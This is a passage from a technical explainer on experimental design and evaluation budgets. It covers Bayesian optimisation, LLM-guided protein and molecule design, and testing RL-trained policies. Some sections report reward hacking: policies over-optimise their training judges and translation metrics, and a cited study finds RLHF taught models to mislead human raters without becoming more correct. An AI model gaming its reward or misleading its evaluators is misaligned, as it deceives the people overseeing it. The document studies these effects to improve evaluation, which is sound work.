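A test is useful here if it might beat the best result so far. Expected improvement, a simple form of the value of information, averages the possible gain and counts any result below the current best as a gain of zero. If the predictor gives a design a score of μ with uncertainty σ, and the best result so far is f*, then

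EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the best result is 1.0. Candidate A has a predicted score of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.4, so z = −0.5 and

EI = −0.2 × 0.309 + 0.4 × 0.352 = 0.079.

Candidate B has a higher predicted score, 0.9, but an uncertainty of only 0.1. Its z is −1, and

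EI = −0.1 × 0.159 + 0.1 × 0.242 = 0.008.

A's expected improvement over the record is nearly ten times B's. A has a 31% chance of beating the record, compared with 16% for B, and its average margin when it does is about 0.26, compared with 0.05 for B.

If A might be impossible to make, the developer can multiply its expected improvement by the probability of success. A remains the better choice unless that probability is below about 11%.

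Noise can distort the calculation by inflating f*. If 96 recipes all have a true score of 1.0 and each measurement has a standard error of 8.5%, the highest reading will be about 1.21. Using that reading as f* would cut A's expected improvement to 0.032 and B's to almost nothing. It is safer to use the predictor's estimate for the best recipe, which accounts for noise, or to retest the recipe with the highest reading.

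### Why a batch needs variety

The formula scores each candidate separately. If a laboratory tests the 96 candidates with the highest scores, many may be small variations on the same design, which will succeed or fail together.

Suppose the developer can test one more design alongside A. A near-copy of A has the same expected improvement on its own, 0.079, but the two results will be almost identical, so the expected improvement from testing both is still only 0.079. An unrelated design with the same prediction and uncertainty as A raises it to 0.144. An unrelated design with the same uncertainty but a predicted score of only 0.7 raises it to 0.122, so it is a much better second choice than the near-copy despite its lower prediction.

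One way to build a varied batch is to choose the best candidate, pretend its test gave exactly the predicted score, refit the predictor, and choose again. The pretended result reduces the uncertainty around the first choice, so nearly identical candidates lose most of their expected improvement and the next choice is usually less similar to the first.

When choosing a batch, a developer also has to guard against a predictor that is confidently wrong. With 96 wells, the developer might use 64 for designs chosen this way, 16 for random candidates, 8 for repeats of the best earlier designs and 8 for the reference recipe. If results vary by 17% between wells, averaging the eight reference wells gives the plate's overall level to within about 6%.

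### Evidence from recorded measurements

In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) replayed 36 existing sets of protein measurements as if the results were arriving one plate at a time. Each run started with measurements of 96 randomly chosen variants and revealed 96 more in each of six rounds, for a total of 672.

They compared choosing variants at random with a rule called upper confidence bound (UCB), which picks the variants whose prediction plus a multiple of its uncertainty is highest. In some runs, the language model Claude Opus 5 could also change the predictor, for example its input features. The table's ranking score is a transformed correlation between the predicted and true order of unseen variants. Recovery is roughly the share of the best 10% of those variants that the predictor ranked in its top 96.

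| Changes to the predictor | Choice of variants | Ranking score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0.603 | 0.349 |
| None | UCB | 0.589 | 0.383 |
| By Opus 5 | Random | 0.647 | 0.358 |
| By Opus 5 | UCB | 0.576 | 0.406 |
| By Opus 5, in every round | Opus 5 sets the rule | 0.590 | 0.391 |
| By Opus 5, in the first round only | Opus 5 sets the rule | 0.600 | 0.390 |

The best rule depends on what the predictor is for. When Opus 5 changed the predictor, random choice gave the best overall ranking, while UCB was best at finding the top variants. UCB therefore suits a developer who needs one excellent protein, and including many random variants suits one who needs reliable scores across the whole range.

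Letting Opus 5 revise its decisions after every plate had no detectable benefit over a single recommendation at the start. Giving it full control improved recovery but did not beat random changes on ranking, the comparison Zeng and Luo had specified in advance. The gains from letting it change only the predictor come from exploratory comparisons.

Adding diversity to the selection did not help much either. A rule that did so, UCB, and picking the highest predictions all achieved recovery between 0.380 and 0.384. But recovery measures how well the final predictor finds good variants among those nobody tested, so it doesn't show which rule chose the best variants to test.

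### Molecule design with a fixed number of scores

*Sample Efficiency Matters* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark called Practical Molecular Optimization (PMO). It lets each method score up to 10,000 molecules on each of 23 tasks, such as designing a molecule that resembles a known drug or that should act on a certain protein. A program calculates every score, so all the results are simulated. The main measure is the average score of the ten best molecules found so far, averaged over the whole run, which rewards methods that find good molecules early.

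The table shows where six of the 25 methods placed.

| Method | Type | Place |
|---|---|---|
| REINVENT | Reinforcement learning on a network that writes molecules as text | 1 |
| Graph GA | Evolutionary search that mutates and combines molecules | 2 |
| GP BO | Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process | 4 |
| MolPAL | Screening guided by a predictor | 13 |
| Screening | Random choice from a list of about 250,000 molecules | 19 |
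| MolDQN | Reinforcement learning that builds molecules atom by atom | 25 |

Reinforcement learning methods ranked both first and last, so a method's starting point matters more than whether it uses reinforcement learning. MolDQN uses much of its budget on unstable or impractical molecules. Adding a predictor improved screening considerably but helped evolutionary search less reliably. GP BO, which adds a predictor to Graph GA, beat Graph GA on 12 of the 23 tasks but had a lower total score.

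At $5,000 a test, 10,000 scores would cost $50 million. With only a few hundred scores, no method solved more than the easiest tasks. Gao and colleagues also tuned most methods with repeated trial runs on two of the tasks, which a developer testing real samples can't afford. A laboratory usually runs its campaign once, so a method's bad runs matter as much as its average. The researchers suggest judging methods by their worst case when tests are expensive.

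Later work uses much smaller budgets. *MolLIBRA* (2026) limits each task to 1,000 scores, and *SEISMO* (2026), which uses a language-model agent, limits its main tests to 50. *Sample Efficient Generative Optimization for Molecular Design* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results with 100 scores against methods allowed 1,000. But it compares its method's single best molecule with the average of the other methods' ten best, which is an easier standard to meet.

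Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, started Claude Opus 5 with ten random molecules and had it propose 20 batches of ten, for a total of 210 scores. Opus 5 chose each batch just by reading the earlier results. On the four tasks they show in detail, it did better than REINVENT and Bayesian optimisation with the same number of scores. Across all 23 tasks, its ten best molecules averaged 0.596. GenMol, a model trained specifically on drug-like molecules, reached 0.590, and ExLLM, which builds a more elaborate search around a language model, reached 0.738.

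Some of this ability may come from memory. On standard mathematical test functions, Opus 5 beat Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement in most cases, but it sometimes recognised the function from the results and recalled where the optimum was. When Hu and colleagues disguised the functions, Opus 5 did worse on the harder ones, while Bayesian optimisation was unaffected. Many PMO tasks reward similarity to a known drug, which a language model could also recognise, but a new drug target has no published answer to recall.

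### Training protein models on measurements

Developers can also use laboratory results to directly train the model that proposes designs. Widatalla, Borah and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO*, applied DPO to a model that writes protein sequences to fit a given shape. The shape serves as the question, two sequences serve as the answers, and the more stable sequence is the preferred answer. One version also uses how much the two sequences differ in stability.

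The model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on about 660,000 existing stability measurements from 403 small proteins. On proteins held out from training, this raised the correlation between the model's scores and measured stability from 0.55 to at least 0.72. Training the model only to imitate the stabilising variants raised it to 0.59. On two other datasets, DPO improved on the original model's results, while imitation made them slightly worse. The unstable variants were therefore useful training data, which is a reason to keep poor results from every round.

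The team then made 45 new versions of a flu protein used in vaccines and tested them in the laboratory. Twenty-seven were more stable than the natural protein, with melting temperatures up to 17 °C higher. Because this comparison is with the natural protein, the count alone isn't enough to tell how much DPO improved on the original model.

Forty-five tests were enough because others had already run 660,000. The training also took place only once, on a fixed dataset, so it provides little evidence about learning over several rounds. The review *Steering generative models for protein design* describes a case closer to reinforcement learning, in which a team trained a protein model on experimental measurements to produce brighter variants of the fluorescent protein CreiLOV. A penalty for drifting from the original model limited how unusual the variants could become.

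### Laboratories run with language models

Earlier systems such as Coscientist and ChemCrow connected language models to laboratory tools, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that they automated only parts of the experimental cycle in narrow setups. More recent projects have run the whole cycle for days or months.

In Smith and colleagues' study, GPT-5 designed each plate of recipes, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran it, and the results went back to GPT-5. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a language model sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the individual experiments. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) uses a simpler task, mixing dyes to match a target absorption spectrum, and tries both Bayesian optimisation and a language model as the decision-maker. All the results in the table come from real experiments.

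| Task | Number of experiments | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-free protein synthesis | 29,527 recipes in six rounds | $698 per gram, reported by another laboratory | $422 per gram |
| Chemical reaction in a flow system | 23 in five days | 30% yield | 59% yield |
| Matching dye mixtures | 48 in each of six campaigns | Error above 1 absorbance unit with random mixtures | Average error of 0.01 |

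The protein project had by far the largest budget, and its 40% saving per gram is the hardest to attribute. The cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, while the yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. Roughly five-sixths of the fall in cost per litre came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, and the standard protocol set those amounts, not GPT-5. GPT-5's recipes still had to produce more protein from less extract. But halfway through, the team also changed the DNA, improved the extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper describing the earlier record. Performance jumped in the next round, but it is unknown how much each change contributed. The results include no comparison with Bayesian optimisation or random recipes.

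In the first three rounds, the team also had another language model critique the designs in the role of a senior scientist, and used its scores to help decide which to run. Some of the best recipes came from designs it had scored poorly.

The small wells were also an imperfect proxy for larger containers. Among the six best recipes, the one with the highest yield in 384-well plates had the second-lowest yield in the larger tubes used for the final comparison, probably because the reactions get different amounts of oxygen. Smith and colleagues therefore retested a varied selection of promising recipes in larger containers.

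*La Agente Óptima* gives a better idea of what a small budget can achieve, although its baseline is only the yield before optimisation. In another campaign, to adjust how far a droplet spreads on a surface, the system detected and corrected a measurement failure. It reduced the droplet's contact angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, 1.8° above the target range of 64° to 66°. An ordinary optimisation algorithm would have treated the faulty readings as real, so catching such errors may be the most useful job for a language model in a laboratory.

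In the dye experiments, the language model needed fewer iterations than Bayesian optimisation. Absorption is a favourable case for a language model, because the absorbances of mixed dyes add up in a nearly predictable way and the model has already learned the physics. Each iteration also took only about five minutes, so neither method had to choose a large batch without feedback.

### Reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation or screening

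None of these studies compared all three methods on real samples with the same budget. With 10,000 simulated scores, the best reinforcement learning method beat Bayesian optimisation, and both did far better than screening. With 672 recorded measurements, UCB found slightly more of the top variants than random choice did (0.383 against 0.349).

Screening is the better choice when there is time for only one round, or when the predictor is no better than guessing. A plate of 96 randomly chosen designs has a 62% chance of including one from the top 1% of the list, and 672 designs are almost certain to include one. The chance of finding one from the top 0.1% is 9% with 96 tests and 49% with 672. Screening is therefore adequate when good designs are fairly common, and it has the advantage that all the tests can run at once.

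Bayesian optimisation suits projects that can run dozens to hundreds of tests over several rounds, especially when the design has only a few adjustable quantities, such as temperature and concentration. Its predictions aren't useful until it has some results, so the first batch is in effect a small screen.

Reinforcement learning directly on laboratory results makes little sense at this scale, since 672 tests in plates of 96 allow only seven updates. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when there are too many possible designs to list, as with the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, and the developer already has a pretrained generator or a large set of measurements. The developer can then train the generator on the predictor's scores, have it propose 10,000 molecules, and use expected improvement to choose the 96 to make. Training a generator is also useful when the developer expects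 many similar projects, because it can propose designs for the next target too, whereas Bayesian optimisation produces one good design.

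## Checking the trained system with the evaluations that remain

Once training ends, the developer needs to know how much better the expert finds the new policy's memos. The scores collected so far overestimate the improvement, because the reward model was trained on some of them and the developer used others to choose a rubric, a learning rate or a stopping point. Each choice favours whatever happened to do well on those particular memos.

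The developer therefore has to set aside some questions, and the money to judge the answers, before training starts, and use neither until the policy is final. The questions should be a random sample of the work the system will do. For each question, the expert compares a memo from the trained policy with one from the starting policy, in random order and without knowing which is which.

### How many comparisons the test needs

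If the trained policy wins a share p of n independent comparisons with the old policy, the standard error of its win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 comparisons and p near 50%, the standard error is about √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. An observed win rate of 54% then has a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 59%, so the trained policy may be no better than the old one.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

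n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | $245,000 |
| 55% | 780 | $39,000 |
| 60% | 194 | $9,700 |
| 70% | 47 | $2,350 |

Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% would take most of a $50,000 budget, and 400 comparisons would detect the difference only about half the time. Keeping 200 of 1,000 scores for the test is reasonable if the developer would adopt the new policy only at a win rate of around 60%. With the correction estimator, an AI judge that agrees with the expert 85% of the time could make those 200 scores nearly as informative as 400.

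The formula assumes that every comparison comes from a different question. Suppose the developer instead collects four comparisons on each of 100 questions, and results on the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error rises from 2.5 points to 3.4, because a question that suits the new policy affects four comparisons instead of one.

### Picking a winner inflates its score

Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the starting policy, and the developer tests each against that policy in 400 comparisons. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero, which is about 3.8 percentage points here. The checkpoint with the best score will therefore appear to win 53.8% of its comparisons on average, although its true win rate is 50%. There is also a 22% chance that at least one of the ten will look significantly better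 than the starting policy.

Those tests would take 4,000 comparisons. A developer who spreads 400 comparisons over the ten checkpoints has only 40 for each, and the winner's score is then overstated by 12 points on average. Using the same questions for every checkpoint reduces the overstatement, because an easy set of questions raises all the scores together. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average overstatement with 400 comparisons per checkpoint falls from 3.8 points to 2.7.

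Collecting fresh comparisons for the chosen checkpoint removes the selection bias, no matter how the developer chose that checkpoint. The bias returns if the developer reads the result, changes the training and tests on the same questions again, because ten such rounds amount to picking the best of ten checkpoints.

### Testing on chosen items

If the test set has a disproportionate share of the cases where the policy is most likely to fail, the plain average will overstate the error rate. Suppose a pool of 1,000 memos contains 800 routine ones, of which 5% have a serious error, and 200 hard ones, of which 40% do. The true error rate is 12%. If the expert reads 50 of each, she will find about 2.5 errors among the routine memos and 20 among the hard ones, and the plain average will be 22.5%.

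Weighting each memo by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this, as it does for the pairs routed to the expert. A routine memo counts 16 times and a hard one four times, so the estimated number of errors is 2.5 × 16 + 20 × 4 = 120, or 12% of the pool.

The weighted estimate is also more precise than one from 100 randomly chosen memos. The best split, called Neyman allocation, gives each group a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation within it. Here that is 64 routine and 36 hard memos, which give the same precision as about 142 random ones. But the developer doesn't know the standard deviations in advance and has to predict them.

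*Active Testing* (2021) introduced this approach to machine learning under that name, with rules that choose each test item in the light of earlier results. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use weights suited to picking items one at a time:

estimate = (1/M) Σ v_m ℓ_m, with v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1 ].

N is the number of items in the pool, M is the number that receive labels, ℓ_m is the loss on the m-th item chosen, and q_m is the probability that the rule picked that item from those remaining. Under random choice, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If the first of 100 picks from a pool of 1,000 was twice as likely as under random choice, its weight is 0.55.

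Berrada and colleagues had a language model predict the labels from a few examples, and favoured items with a large predicted loss. On four text-classification datasets, this cut the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32%. With the same reduction, a developer could get the precision of 400 random labels from about 272, saving $6,400 at $50 per label. However, the models they tested are now old, and sorting sentences into categories is much simpler than judging memos. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks where the model writes its answer, and reports results close to those of an ideal Neyman allocation.

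In one of Berrada and colleagues' tests, active selection did badly because many of the dataset's labels were wrong. Any weighted test has this weakness. An item that looks easy is unlikely to be selected, so it gets a large weight when it is, and one careless verdict on it can distort the whole estimate. Their method for estimating the error from a single run was also slightly overconfident, since its 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

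*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) instead uses the labels to improve a predictor, then averages its predictions over the whole pool. Berrada and colleagues avoided this because a crude predictor's errors would carry over directly into the result. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines the weights with the correction estimator. With this method, the most useful memos to check are those the AI judge may be wrong about, which are not always those on which the policy may fail.

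### Testing with the judge used in training

A final test that uses the training judge can't reveal over-optimisation against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), all the policies trained on small judges with 1.7 billion parameters eventually earned very high scores from those judges. But a separate judge with 120 billion parameters gave very low scores to the policies whose training judges did not reason before scoring. Policies trained on reasoning judges did better, but they also got worse as training continued.

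A contest in machine translation provides a comparison with people. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a system from Tencent that they trained by reinforcement learning on the reward

r = 0.2 BLEU + 0.4 XCOMET + 0.4 DeepSeek-V3.

BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation, XCOMET is a learned quality metric, and DeepSeek-V3 is a language model used as a judge. The contest's automatic ranking mostly combined five metrics, including a smaller version of XCOMET and two language-model judges. The system came first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated. Zheng and colleagues took its high automatic scores as a sign that the translations matched human preferences.

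Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report the human evaluation in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For 14 of the language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. Each passage received two scores, and each system received roughly 330 to 450 scores. In the human ranking, the Tencent system was close enough to the best to share first place in only two of the 16 pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean.

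The table compares its scores from GPT-4.1, one of the two language-model judges, with its human scores. People scored only the half of the passages that the systems translated most differently, so small gaps mean little.

| From English into | GPT-4.1's score | Human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 75.0 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| Icelandic | 83.9 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 87.8 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
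| Japanese | 89.6 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Czech | 89.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Serbian | 83.3 | 92.2 | 94.2 |

The Arabic score is probably due to a single fault. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Many automatic metrics would miss this error, but a few hundred human scores were enough to reveal it.

The system was still the best in 10 language pairs among entrants that kept to the contest's limits on models and data, so training on the metrics may well have improved the translations. But the metrics overstated its lead over other systems. Kocmi and colleagues suggest the training signal as a possible cause, and they saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations. Confirming the cause would require training a second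 version of the system on different metrics.

When the organisers released the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), they warned of a bias towards systems that use quality metrics to choose their output, and said that the human ranking would replace the automatic one. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning a translation system on one metric also strongly distorts its scores on related metrics, so testing with a different metric is not a safe substitute for human evaluation.

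### Testing against real use

Programming agents often train on automatic tests, but a project's maintainers want more from a change than passing tests. METR, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, without telling them who had written each one. The agents' average success rate was 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' verdicts than by SWE-bench's tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Some changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written.

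That figure depends on a useful control. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the gap would have been 34.9 points. A developer testing legal memos could likewise mix in some by experienced lawyers to see how often the expert rejects good work.

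METR's agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest dates from 2025. The study also doesn't show that training on tests caused the gap.

Simulated users are another proxy that can mislead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models, each playing a customer, with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulated customers also gave more positive feedback.

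An AI judge's overall win rate is sometimes close to the one humans give. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the authors judged 200 comparisons and gave the trained policies win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. Each agreed with the AI on only about 75% of individual comparisons, so the disagreements must have largely cancelled out.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four AI judges gave the trained policy win rates of 56.7% to 62.0%, while the majority vote of human annotators gave it 50.7%. The human figure is lower mainly because people declared more ties. When ties are excluded, the policy won 85% of comparisons by the human majority vote and 83% by the AI majority vote. The annotators were not experts, and the test was small.

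Human judges can miss the same errors as the proxy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback raised people's approval of answers by 6 to 14 points but barely made the answers more correct. People also accepted wrong answers more often after the training. If the expert spent 30 minutes on each memo during training and works at the same pace in the final test, they may miss errors that training made harder to notice. For $5,000, the developer could pay for two hours of review on each of 25 test memos, including a check of every citation.

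### Judging a claim of "ten times fewer labels"

Published claims about saving labels need the same care. In the Google DeepMind study of online learning, Asghari and colleagues report that their method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match an ordinary method trained on 200,000. It updates a 9-billion-parameter model after every 64 comparisons and asks about the pairs on which 100 small reward predictors disagree most. Five checks help in interpreting such a result.

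1. Find out who supplied the labels. Here a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human choices, made every comparison and also judged the final test. The test can't expose answers that this model overrates. It also drew its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one that the learner's reward model assumes, whereas real people's preferences may not fit that formula.

2. Look for a random baseline that differs only in how it picks pairs. The tenfold figure comes from a comparison with offline training, which collects every comparison on the starting model's answers. Asghari and colleagues also ran their online method with random pairs, and it too did much better than offline training. Selection therefore accounts for only part of the saving.

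3. Add the labels used for tuning and checking. The team developed all its methods by trial and error, using 1,000 prompts to compare settings and another 1,000 for the final results. Keeping the two sets apart was good practice, but the headline counts only training labels. If each method took 20 trials of 1,000 judgements, the totals would be 40,000 and 220,000, a saving of 5.5 times.

4. Price the extra computation. The new method writes 32 answers for each comparison and the offline method writes four. With a tenth of the comparisons, that comes to about 640,000 answers against 800,000, so extra writing doesn't explain the result. Other selection rules are less economical, such as the one that made each cycle of Oh and colleagues' training 20 times as long.

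5. Count the seeds. Asghari and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated each run. A single run can flatter a method, and Melikidze and colleagues' best selection rule looked weaker when they averaged five seeds.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels achieving what would otherwise take a billion. They got this figure by extending a fitted curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the offline method used. In their projection, the saving grows with the number of labels, so even if the projection is right, a developer with only 1,000 labels should expect much less than a tenfold saving.
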